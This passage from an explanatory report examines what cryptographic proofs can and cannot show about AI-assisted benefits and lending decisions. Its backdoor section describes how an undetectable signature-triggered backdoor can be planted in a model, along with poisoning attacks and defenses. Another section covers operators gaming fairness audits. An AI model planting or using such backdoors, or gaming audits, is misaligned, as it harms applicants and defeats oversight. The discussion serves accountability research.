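| FairProof | Individual fairness for one applicant | About 130 weights | 1 to 4 minutes per applicant |
| OATH | Similar approval rates | 130 weights measured, 42.5 million estimated | 0.006 and 9.7 seconds per decision |
| FairZK | A fairness score | 47 million weights | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | Small changes do not alter the answer | 2.9 million weights | 4 to 6 minutes per input |

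These sizes are large enough for a credit scorecard, but the warehouse worker's claim went through a language model with billions of weights. None of these systems has proved anything about a model of that kind.

### Proving how the operator trained the model

An operator may also promise that it trained its model only on approved data or by an approved method. For a full proof of training, it commits to the training data, the starting weights, the settings and the seed that determines the order of the examples. It then proves each training step.

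Suppose a model has a single weight of 2, which it multiplies by its input. For an input of 3 it predicts 6, but the correct answer in the training data is 9. The squared error is 9, and its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18, which raises the prediction to 6.54. The proof shows that the example came from the committed data and that the arithmetic is correct, without revealing the example or the numbers in the calculation. The next step must start from the committed new weight, and the final committed weight must match the model that the operator uses for decisions.

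A real model has millions of weights and trains for thousands of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists how long earlier systems took to prove training. Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove a single step for an image network with 10 million weights, so a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Even for logistic regression with about 1,000 weights, another system needed an hour for the commitments and ten minutes for the proof.

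zkLLMPoT, which appeared in October 2026, leaves out the training steps. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The measure is the loss, which adds up −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues added these times up from tests of separate operations on artificial data, so they are not measurements of a complete audit.

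zkLLMPoT proves a model's test result, although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training". It does not verify the training data, the starting weights or any of the training steps. A vendor could use it to show that a model predicts medical text well, but not that the model learned from licensed medical records. The test could also miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger.

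*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) addresses where the training data came from. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of an approved dataset. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and each answer comes with a proof that links it to a model bound to that dataset. Generating a proof takes less than a second because the method does not prove the individual training steps, so it does not show whether the developer followed the approved procedure. The paper describes the link between model and data as a statistical guarantee. Evidence that a model learned from one dataset also does not rule out that it learned from others.

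Even a complete proof of training would not show whether the training data was good. If the benefits agency trained a model on ten years of past decisions in which its officials had been too strict with back injuries, the proof would confirm only that the model had learned from those decisions.

### When a lender says "proved fair"

A lender that chooses the test cases, or sees them before it fixes its model, can tailor the model to them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can score over 99% in such an audit and below 30% on new cases of the same kind. They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. The lender can't do this if it commits to its model before the auditor tests it on fresh cases, as in zkLLMPoT. OATH avoids the problem by counting real applications, and FairProof by using each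 applicant's own data. Luck and colleagues rated both resilient, although Luck co-wrote a later version of the OATH paper.

Auditing with fresh cases is expensive, because the auditor can't safely reuse cases the lender has seen and needs a large sample to get a precise answer. With 1,000 cases from each group and approval rates around 50%, chance alone can easily move the measured gap by 4 percentage points in either direction. A measured gap of 3 points could then mean a true gap of zero or 7 points.

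A lender could also pass the audit with one model and decide applications with another. A commitment prevents this only if someone checks later decisions against it, either with a proof for every decision or with a random sample like OATH's. Like other spot checks, the sample protects overall approval rates but does little to protect an individual applicant. Each new version of the model also needs its own audit, and even an unchanged model can develop a fairness gap when different people start to apply.

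A harder objection to answer is that the lender can choose a definition of fairness that suits it. Suppose Adam, Ben, Carl, Ella and Fay would repay their loans and the other three would not. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those five. It would satisfy two other definitions that OATH can check, which require equal approval rates for men and women who would repay, and for men and women who would not. But it would approve 75% of the men and only 50% of the women. To equalise the overall rates, it would have to refuse someone who would repay or lend to someone who would not.

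OATH's separate pass marks have the same effect as the six extra points for women, so a lender that used them to pass the group test could fail the individual test. Separate pass marks would probably also be illegal in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by sex. The audit in the third phase would work just as well with a single pass mark.

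A lender can prove its results under several definitions of fairness at once, which at least shows the public which ones it falls short on. It cannot meet all of them when the groups differ, so a legislature or regulator has to choose the definition and the permitted gap before the audit. The lender could then make a narrower claim than "proved fair", for example that its approval rates for men and women differed by less than 5 percentage points across all its applications in 2026.

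### Would a proved explanation help?

None of this explains why the lender refused Fay. Systems such as ExpProof are meant to prove that an operator calculated an explanation correctly from its committed model. An American lender could attach such a proof to the reasons in its refusal letters.

A common way to explain a complicated model is to change the applicant's details slightly many times, run the model on each version and fit a simple formula to the outputs. A proof can show that the lender followed this procedure with the right model and reported the result honestly, but the formula may still describe the model poorly.

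Fay would get more from a proof about a specific change. The lender could prove that the same model would have approved her with five years in the job instead of two. This only requires provable inference on an altered application, which takes little compute for a scorecard. It is also close to what the EU court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But an income of €46,000 would also have been enough, and Fay might reach that sooner. A lender that mentions only the years in the job would leave this out. It would be better to let her choose which changes to test, with a limit on how many, since enough answers would reveal the secret scorecard.

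The warehouse worker could use the same right to ask what the model's proposal would be if the hospital report included its missing second page. The file is too long for a full proof, so an auditor would have to rerun the case. If the proposal changed from refusal to approval, the tribunal would have good reason to look at the missing page.

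## What can no proof establish?

Suppose that proofs can one day cover long case files and that the warehouse worker's refusal passes every check. The log is intact, one proof shows that the audited model wrote the whole reply, and another shows that the model treats men and women alike. The refusal can still be wrong. The file may contain a false fact, the agency's rule may be unlawful, the model may have a hidden flaw, something may have gone wrong before or after the model ran, or the model and the official may have judged the case badly.

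### Genuine data can mislead

A proof shows that one set of numbers follows from another. It can't show that the numbers describe anyone's back or earnings correctly.

The British tax authority, HMRC, had a problem of this kind in 2025, when it looked for people who claimed child benefit while living abroad. It compared its claims with Home Office travel records, without using AI. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, these records included airline bookings that nobody had used, so a family that cancelled a trip could look as if it had left the country. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* explains that HMRC at first stopped payments before telling the families.

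The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout. HMRC confirmed that the claimant was ineligible in 38% of the matches it investigated, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the auditors' announcement, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

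If the Home Office had signed every record and HMRC had proved every comparison, all the signatures and proofs would have been valid. The bookings were real, but a booking is poor evidence that someone travelled.

### Who vouches for the data?

The simplest remedy is for whoever creates a document to sign it. If the hospital signs its whole report, a missing second page can be detected because the signature won't match the shortened report. The agency could still leave out an entire document, so the claimant would need a list of everything in the file. The signature would also be valid if the hospital had mixed up two patients, so the tribunal would still have to trust the hospital's records, though no longer the agency's scanner.

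Verifiable credentials are a standard format for signed statements that people can keep on their phones and show to others. The tax office could issue one stating the claimant's earnings, and the agency could check who had issued it and whether it was still valid. W3C, which sets standards for the web, lists all but two of the specifications for these credentials as official standards in its *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025). However, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) says that the ability to verify a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

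Many banks and employers display data on a website but do not sign it. Software such as TLSNotary lets a claimant prove what the website sent. A screenshot is easy to fake. So is a recording of the encrypted connection, because the browser and the website share a secret key, and anyone who holds it can write a transcript in the website's name. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a witness must therefore take part while the connection is open. If the tribunal cannot take part, a notary can do so instead. The notary sees only encrypted data and signs a statement that the session took place. The claimant can then reveal an account balance without the account number, and prove that the balance matches the session.

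The tribunal has to trust that the notary did not conspire with the claimant, although it can reduce this risk by requiring several notaries to agree. The tribunal must also trust the website as a source, as TLSNotary's *FAQ* notes.

*Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) describes a new Cambridge-led research centre that aims to combine all these kinds of evidence. It has an initial grant of £2.4 million from ARIA, a British research funder. The centre wants to let companies' AI agents check each other's claims about physical goods without seeing trade secrets. Kleppmann acknowledges the objection that cryptography can prove only how one number relates to another, but argues that indirect facts can still be good evidence.

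For example, a steelmaker might want to prove that it used a low-carbon process. It would prove that its bank records were genuine and link each payment to a digital invoice, showing that it had bought hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke. It would also have to prove that it was not reselling somebody else's steel. Signed sensor readings and certificates could also support the claim.

Kleppmann calls the result compelling evidence, which seems fair, since a fraudster would have to falsify many independent records consistently. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* goes further, promising verification "without trusted intermediaries". This is hard to reconcile with the plan, because the buyer still has to trust the bank, the notary, the sensors and whoever issued the certificates.

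The centre's examples concern suppliers and emissions. In benefits decisions, the approach would work best for earnings, because payslips, bank payments and tax records would have to agree, and a clerical error in one of them would stand out. Proving that someone earned nothing is harder, since people can work for cash or have a second account. An agency that demanded such proof would have to look into much more of the claimant's life. Bank records also can't show whether a person with a spinal injury can sit for six hours a day.

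### An unlawful rule

Suppose the standing instructions tell the model to propose refusing anyone who can do six hours of seated work, but the law also requires the agency to consider whether the person can travel to a workplace. Every refusal would still come with a valid proof, as would have been the case with Robodebt's averaging.

The cryptography becomes useful once a court has found the instruction unlawful. The log would show which version of the instructions applied to each claim. The agency could then find everyone it had refused under the unlawful version, and it could not plausibly dispute the list.

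### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The hidden flaw could be a deliberate backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank's tests would not detect the backdoor, because the model is accurate on ordinary applications.

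They proved that such backdoors can be undetectable in two settings. In the first, the inspector can run the model but cannot look inside it. The method works for any model:

1. The company creates a key pair for digital signatures and wraps the model in a program that contains the public key.
2. For each application, the program checks whether the insignificant details spell out a valid signature on the rest.
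3. If they do, the program gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it passes on the model's own answer.

An inspector who found even one input on which the program and the original model differed would in effect have forged a signature, so the result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, so hiding one takes 512 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to put one space or two between words. A 30-page medical file has room for thousands of such choices.

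An inspector who could read the program would see the signature check. The second result covers inspectors who have all the weights and the training data, but only for two types of simple network. The company trains the network exactly as agreed, on the agreed data, and cheats only by drawing the random starting numbers so that they contain a secret direction. A small change to the input in that direction changes the answer.

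An inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to tell these numbers from honestly generated ones. For one type of network, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems also underlie the newer US encryption standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a recently published attack on those standards poses no immediate threat. For the other type of network, the problem is sparse PCA, which here means finding a faint pattern hidden in random noise.

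A proof of training does not help here, because the company did run the right algorithm on the right data. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that either the client must supply the random numbers, the company must prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, must generate them jointly. They consider the problem much harder when the company also provides the expertise, as the benefits agency's vendor does.

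Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice version of the 2022 result, someone without the key can manipulate the model better than its owner can with the key. They also extend the result with a backdoor that works in deep networks and makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. Under standard assumptions, nobody without the key can find such pairs efficiently.

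If the network's first layer compresses n numbers into m, an inspector can beat random guessing by at most about √(m/n), even with unlimited computing power. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the limit is 0.1 for a hundredfold compression. The construction requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues planted backdoors in standard image classifiers. The backdoors worked more than 93% of the time on one common set of test images, and three detection programs did little better than guessing. But the models' accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice.

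A language model processed the warehouse worker's claim. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to such models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that Bogdanov et al. and Choudhary et al. consider impractical. An undetectable backdoor in the agency's model is therefore theoretically possible and nobody can rule it out, but there is no sign that any vendor has planted one.

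Ordinary backdoors are easier to plant and find. An outsider can plant one by slipping in training examples that teach the model to respond to a signal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for inputs that set off backdoors in language models. In one test, the detector scored between 0.987 and 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

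*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a secret key cannot protect backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples. If a model learns to recognise the signal from a certain number of labelled examples, an inspector with as many examples can run the same training to get a detector. But the inspector must first obtain those examples, and the proof does not cover a vendor that edits the weights directly or chooses the random numbers.

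### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see. The defender works out the answer to a suspicious input from other inputs, rather than relying on the model's answer to it.

The lender's score from the fairness example adds income in thousands of euros to twice the years in the job. Adam earns €44,000 and has been in his job for 6 years, so he should get 56 points, but his application might trigger a backdoor. The lender can split it at random into two made-up applications, such as one with €20,000 and 1 year and another with €24,000 and 5 years. The model gives them 22 and 34 points, which add up to 56. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs is unlikely to affect either of these, and the lender can repeat the test with other splits. In the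 real method, each made-up application must also look like one from an ordinary applicant.

The trick works because the correct scores follow a simple formula. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to more complicated formulas and to rules such as shallow decision trees, though they call these results preliminary. It could suit a credit scorecard, but nobody knows how to split a medical file into two random files whose assessments add up to the correct assessment of the original.

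### What happens around the model

A proof of the model's calculation covers only the steps from the finished prompt to the reply. To prepare the prompt, the agency's software may have added standing instructions, searched guidance for relevant passages and looked up the claimant's earnings in another agency's database. The proof would still be valid if the search had returned last year's guidance. The agency can include much of this preparation in the decision record.

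| Step | What the record can contain | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | A commitment to the full text of each version | Whether they state the law correctly |
| Retrieved documents | The search, its results and a hash of the whole collection | Whether the collection was complete and current |
| Calls to other services | A signed answer, or a notary's statement about the session | Whether the answer was true |
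| The official's review | What the screen showed, the times, any changes and a signature | Whether the official considered the case |

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, built a system of this kind for AI agents. A public document lists the agent's components and the type of proof each needs. For calls to a commercial language model, they used notarised web sessions, which typically took less than three times as long as ordinary calls. A notary can confirm that the provider sent the reply, but not which model the provider ran. The design assumes outside services work as specified, and the operator can still withhold results it does not like.

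*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a single proof that covers the data from a website and the agent's calculation with it. The proof includes a check that the data matches the connection's secret key. By TLSNotary's reasoning, this convinces outsiders only if a witness took part, since an agent that holds the key could have made up the data.

### What does an official's approval show?

An official can open every document and sign the refusal without considering any of them. A manager may also have told staff in a meeting to approve nearly all the model's proposals, and the log would not contain that instruction.

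Experiments on how people treat automated advice have had mixed results. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to mention, and some followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. In three Dutch experiments reported in 2023, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. Neither study shows how often officials approve wrong refusals.

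An agency could measure that rate by having an inspector put, for example, 200 deliberately wrong proposals for invented claimants into the officials' queues. If the officials approved 180 of them, a tribunal would know that their review caught only about 10% of such errors. The software could also make officials record a provisional view before showing them the model's proposal, and the log could prove the order of the two entries.

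The best evidence that an official considered a single claim is a written explanation that deals with the facts in the file. A tribunal has to read the explanation to judge whether it does, and the official could have had a language model write it.

### No specification for the right answer

The law does not define "able to work" precisely enough to use in a proof. Two competent doctors can read the same scan and disagree about whether a claimant can do six hours of seated work. Judges can disagree about how to count pain that comes and goes.

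An operator could prove something that resembles correctness, for instance that the committed model agreed with tribunals in 95% of 10,000 past cases. If that rate held for all 2 million yearly decisions, the model would disagree with a tribunal in about 100,000 of them, and the warehouse worker would not know whether their case was one of these. Agreement with tribunals also shows correctness only if the tribunals were right. Proving that the model wrote a set of reasons does not help much either, because a language model can write plausible reasons that had little to do with its answer.

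### Could a "verified" label do harm?

People may take "verified" to mean "correct". Web browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection, whether or not the site was honest. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 people and found that 89% had misconceptions about the padlock. Google decided to replace the icon in Chrome, explaining that nearly all phishing sites displayed it too (quoted in HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*). The harm may have been limited, since only 23 to 44% of survey respondents mentioned the padlock when assessing whether a site was trustworthy.

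The survey is only indirect evidence about tribunals, where the danger is different. A judge with a long list of appeals might treat a passed check as a reason to spend less time on the medical evidence. An agency might also pay for proofs with money it would otherwise have spent on doctors.

Kroll and colleagues see technical checks as a way to ensure that evidence exists for later oversight. This answers the worry well if that oversight takes place. A tribunal that already knows which file, instructions and proposal the official had can spend the hearing on whether the worker can sit for six hours. But in the HMRC case, journalists exposed the faulty travel data, and a "verified" stamp on each suspension would not have given anyone a reason to investigate.

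The law can reduce the danger by not counting a passed check as evidence that the refusal was right. The letter should also avoid the word "verified" unless it explains what was verified. It could state that the public log contains this record and that the named model wrote the proposal from the listed documents. It should add that these checks do not show whether the documents are true or the decision is right.

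## How could the cryptography itself fail?

A passed check helps the warehouse worker's tribunal only if nobody could have faked it. Someone might be able to fake it if a developer left a rule out of the program, the proof method has a design flaw, a thief has the agency's signing key, or the underlying mathematics is weaker than people believed. A coding error casts doubt on every proof that relied on the faulty program, including those in old cases, while a stolen signing key mainly casts doubt on anything signed after the theft.

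### A valid proof of the wrong program

To use a SNARK, developers rewrite a program as a set of equations over a finite field, called a circuit. A proof shows that the prover knows numbers that satisfy all the equations. If the developers forget to include a rule, the proof does not enforce it.

Suppose the agency wants to prove that a claimant earned more than the legal limit. Earnings run from 0 to 100, in hundreds of euros, the limit is 60, and the field has 101 elements. The prover supplies the difference d, and the circuit should enforce two rules:

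- 60 + d = earnings
- d is between 1 and 40

If the developer leaves out the second rule, the agency can "prove" that a claimant who earned 50 was over the limit. The agency sets d to 91, because 60 + 91 = 151, which wraps round to 50. The proof system is sound, and the proof is valid for the one equation in the circuit. Ordinary testing would probably miss the error, because honest software always supplies the right d.

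Mistakes like this are common. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 vulnerabilities reported in SNARK systems between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of the 99 were missing or insufficient constraints, as in the example. Of all 141, 124 let a prover convince a verifier of something false, 14 caused problems with true statements, and three leaked hidden data. The most common cause of circuit errors, with 34 cases, was mistranslating ordinary program logic into equations.

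The survey can't show how often such errors occur in AI systems, because it drew mainly on blockchain projects and many of the reports did not demonstrate a working attack. But 75 of the 107 security audits it examined found at least one vulnerability specific to SNARKs, so the benefits agency should expect its own circuit to contain some. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed criminal attack, but this is only mildly reassuring because a forged zero-knowledge proof hides the data that would expose it.

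They recommend adding range checks like the missing rule above, documenting circuits thoroughly, and using specialised testing tools and programming languages that make omissions less likely. The agency should also pay outsiders to try to prove false statements. If they find an error after the system is in use, correcting the circuit will not repair the earlier proofs. An auditor would have to rerun the affected cases, which is possible only if someone has kept the files and the model.

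### What FlashProve's formal proofs cover

The FlashProve team tried to rule out some of these errors with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. They proved in Lean that the protocol accepts honest proofs, is sound and is zero-knowledge.

The release contains two programs for checking a FlashProve proof. One, written in Lean, is slow, but the team has proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other, written in C++, is fast and meant for everyday use, but has no such guarantee. Pogorelec reports that the two programs agreed on every test proof. A tribunal could use the fast program for routine appeals and the slow one when a claimant disputes the result.

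The paper, the formal protocol in Lean and the running code are three versions of the system, and the team does not promise that they match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. If the formal protocol had left out the rule for choosing an expert, for example, the theorem could still be correct, but the protocol would let a vendor run the wrong expert. The team supplies an interactive tool to help with this comparison.

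No part of the program that generates the proofs has been formally verified. This matters more to the vendor than to the claimant, because a bug in the program could leak the secret weights, whereas the verifier should reject a false statement no matter what software produced the proof.

Narrowing the gap between formal protocols and running code may soon take less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code, the form a computer runs, of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years. Similar work could connect FlashProve's fast verifier to the Lean version, but a person would still have to confirm that the formal statement describes the right model.

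### False proofs from a standard method

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. In a flaw known as Frozen Heart, developers left some public values out of the hash, so a prover could adjust those values to make a false proof pass. Chaliasos and colleagues attribute the omission to incomplete descriptions in the original papers. Developers could fix the flaw by hashing everything the method requires.

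In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that a widely used protocol could fail even when developers followed the method correctly. The protocol is GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which checks a calculation layer by layer with the sum-check protocol. It is sound when a live verifier picks the random numbers. The non-interactive version is vulnerable because the program under test can calculate the hash itself. A simplified version of the attack, again with 101 field elements, works like this:

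1. The dishonest prover writes a program that contains a copy of the hash function.
2. While it runs, the program works out which "random" numbers the verifier will use, for example 7 and 3.
3. It outputs the pair (3, 94), but the prover claims that the output was (0, 0).
4. The verifier compares the two pairs only through a weighted total. For the real output, this is 3×7 + 94×3 = 303, which wraps round to 0. The total for the claimed output is also 0, so the verifier accepts.

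A live verifier would choose the numbers after the program had finished, so the program could only guess them.

Khovratovich and colleagues showed that, for any program and any answer, they could build a second program that behaves identically on every input but lets a dishonest prover pass verification with that answer. An auditor who only ran test cases would find nothing wrong with it. The standard security argument for Fiat–Shamir does not cover this attack because it treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no program could contain. A soundness theorem with the same assumption would not cover it either, even if Lean had checked every step.

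Polyhedra responded by changing Expander, its GKR system, to hash the prover's first commitment many times in a row. A program with too few layers can't complete the same chain of hashes, so it can't predict the verifier's numbers. This blocks the published attack but doesn't prove that the repaired system is safe against all others.

The 2025 attack matters to designers of proofs for AI models because GKR is built for layered computations, which makes it a good fit for neural networks. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* describes it as mathematically tailor-made for them. Fiat–Shamir is used even more widely than GKR, including in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, but the attack exploits the way GKR checks an output and does not automatically work against other protocols.

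Nobody has used the attack to fake a language model's decision. To do so, the benefits agency's vendor would have to hide a hash calculation inside the program it proves. This would be difficult in an ordinary language model because common hash functions need a long sequence of steps. Hiding it would be easier in custom software around the model. The tribunal should therefore accept proofs only for a published architecture and published surrounding code, which an expert has read as well as tested.

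### A stolen signing key

The hackers who broke into DigiNotar in 2011 could use the company's own keys, so they did not need to break the underlying mathematics. Someone who stole the benefits agency's key could likewise sign false records, receipts and log roots, and every signature would be valid. The memory attacks on trusted hardware also let an attacker produce false attestations with valid signatures.

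The roots the agency published before the theft still protect the older records. A thief can backdate a new refusal to last year and sign it, but can't place it under last year's root. That would require finding a second record with the same hash, and the signing key doesn't help with that. A thief would also need some of the witnesses' keys to show different people different versions of the log.

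The theft of a signing key could also give a dishonest agency an excuse. Suppose the warehouse worker has a signed receipt for a record that the agency never logged. The agency could say that a thief signed it, and the signature alone would not show whether this was true. The law should therefore require agencies to report a theft immediately and to show that any receipt they dispute is forged. A worker who also has an inclusion proof for a root from before the theft would not depend on the signature.

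The agency can reduce the risk from stolen keys by keeping its keys in devices that sign data without releasing the key, and by replacing the keys regularly. It should use separate keys for receipts and roots, and give each official their own. When it withdraws a key, it should log the time, so that a tribunal can accept signatures from before a theft and question later ones.

Some SNARKs also depend on a secret setup, in which someone generates public parameters from random numbers and then destroys those numbers. Chaliasos and colleagues warn that anyone who keeps the numbers can forge proofs. They could do so from the first day, so the tribunal could not use earlier roots to tell real proofs from false ones. If the vendor performed the setup alone, the tribunal would again have to trust the vendor. Several independent parties can instead perform it together, which keeps it safe as long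 as at least one of them destroys their share. The agency could also choose a SNARK that needs no secret setup.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the software that uses it would not remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

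The US government reacted on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA) told those responsible for national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography, in a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). A joint government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order had already moved the federal deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

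NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that this assessment appears to cover only Anthropic's published work on lattices, which is separate from the secret findings. The two companies are therefore the main public source of assurance that the secret findings do not weaken the standards. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at any future results, so outsiders may have to wait for details. For now, the benefits agency has to rely on other organisations' assurances.

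It can at least identify the mathematics each of its tools depends on. The table's SNARK entries follow Chaliasos and colleagues. The entries in the last two rows are on the list of approved US algorithms that Stern (2026) presented in March.

| Tool | What it rests on | Effect of a large quantum computer | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common signatures, such as ECDSA and Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | Would break it | Forged records, receipts and roots |
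| SNARKs with very short proofs, such as Groth16 | Elliptic curves | Would break it | Proofs of false statements |
| SNARKs built on Merkle trees | Hashes | No known practical attack | Proofs of false statements |
| Merkle trees and hash chains | Hashes | No known practical attack | A changed record that still fits an old root |
| ML-DSA signatures | Lattices | No known practical attack | Forged records, receipts and roots |
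| LMS and XMSS signatures | Hashes | No known practical attack | Forged signatures |

The table does not show which methods the undisclosed findings affect. But NIST's post-quantum standards include a signature method built entirely from hashes, so the companies' assurance about the standards gives some indirect reassurance about Merkle trees that use the same hash functions. SNARKs built on hashes have longer proofs, but they avoid the secret setup and elliptic curves, which are sets of points that a computer can combine easily but cannot feasibly separate again.

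The security of lattice cryptography is also somewhat uncertain. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examined Anthropic's published attack, which requires a large quantum computer. Against the current standards, the attack needs far more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough for it to break the smallest versions. The group nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon. According to Otto, Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the standards over the long run.

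CIRG still recommends switching, at the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages people to combine methods based on different mathematics, and to design systems in which they can quickly replace any one method. For the benefits agency, this means recording which method it used for each signature and proof, and not building the whole log around a single method.

Protecting secrecy is more urgent than protecting signatures. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If someone copied the warehouse worker's medical file on its way to the vendor, stronger encryption next year will not protect that copy. If someone learns to forge signatures later, the damage is smaller, provided the agency can show that its own signatures existed before anyone could forge them.

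### Keeping a record for 20 years

Suppose the refusal in December 2026 also lowers the worker's pension, and the worker disputes it in 2046. Some of today's cryptographic methods will probably be obsolete by then, so somebody has to renew the evidence before each method weakens. All the dates below except the first are invented.

1. In December 2026, the agency logs the record and signs the day's root. An outside service adds a time stamp, which is itself a signature, based on elliptic curves.
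2. In 2028, before those signatures become unsafe, a service that uses ML-DSA stamps the old root together with the old signature and time stamp. Someone who learns to forge elliptic-curve signatures in 2035 can produce a false stamp for 2026, but can't get it under the stamp from 2028.
3. In 2038, cryptographers report progress against the hash function. Another stamp on the old root would not be enough, because someone might later find a different file that fits it. The agency hashes the original files again with a stronger function, builds a new Merkle tree, and has its root stamped together with all the earlier evidence.
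4. In 2046, the tribunal starts with the newest stamp and works backwards. Each stamp shows that the evidence before it already existed while the older method was still safe.

Renewing the stamps takes little work, because the agency can put all its daily roots, about 5,000 after 20 years, into one tree and have a single root stamped. Rehashing the files takes longer. If each file is 5 megabytes, 20 years of claims come to 200 terabytes, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would need a little over two days.

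The agency can gain more time by signing each root twice, with an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature. The tribunal's software must require both, so that a forger has to break two schemes based on unrelated mathematics. If it accepted either signature, it would be only as safe as the weaker one. A lattice signature paired with a hash-based one would be a more cautious choice, because neither the two companies nor the US government has named the methods that the new findings affect. The hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS would suit an agency that signs one root a day, but the agency must track which one-time keys it has used, because using one twice can allow forgeries.

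The new signatures are also long. An elliptic-curve signature typically takes 64 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature at the highest security level takes 4,627, more than the 2,953 bytes that fit in the largest QR code. The agency could print two codes on the letter, or print only the inclusion proof and let the claimant's software download the signed root.

Proofs about the model also need timestamps. A 2026 timestamp would show that a SNARK existed before anyone could break its mathematics. It would not help if the circuit lacked a necessary rule, because the vendor could have exploited that error from the first day.

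Renewal can come too late, because a new stamp only protects evidence that was still genuine when it was stamped. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found have always existed, and someone else may have discovered them earlier and kept quiet. Printing each root in an official journal adds protection that doesn't depend on any signature, because a forger would have to replace the paper copies in libraries. The printed root still depends on its hash function, so the files beneath it would need rehashing before that function is broken.

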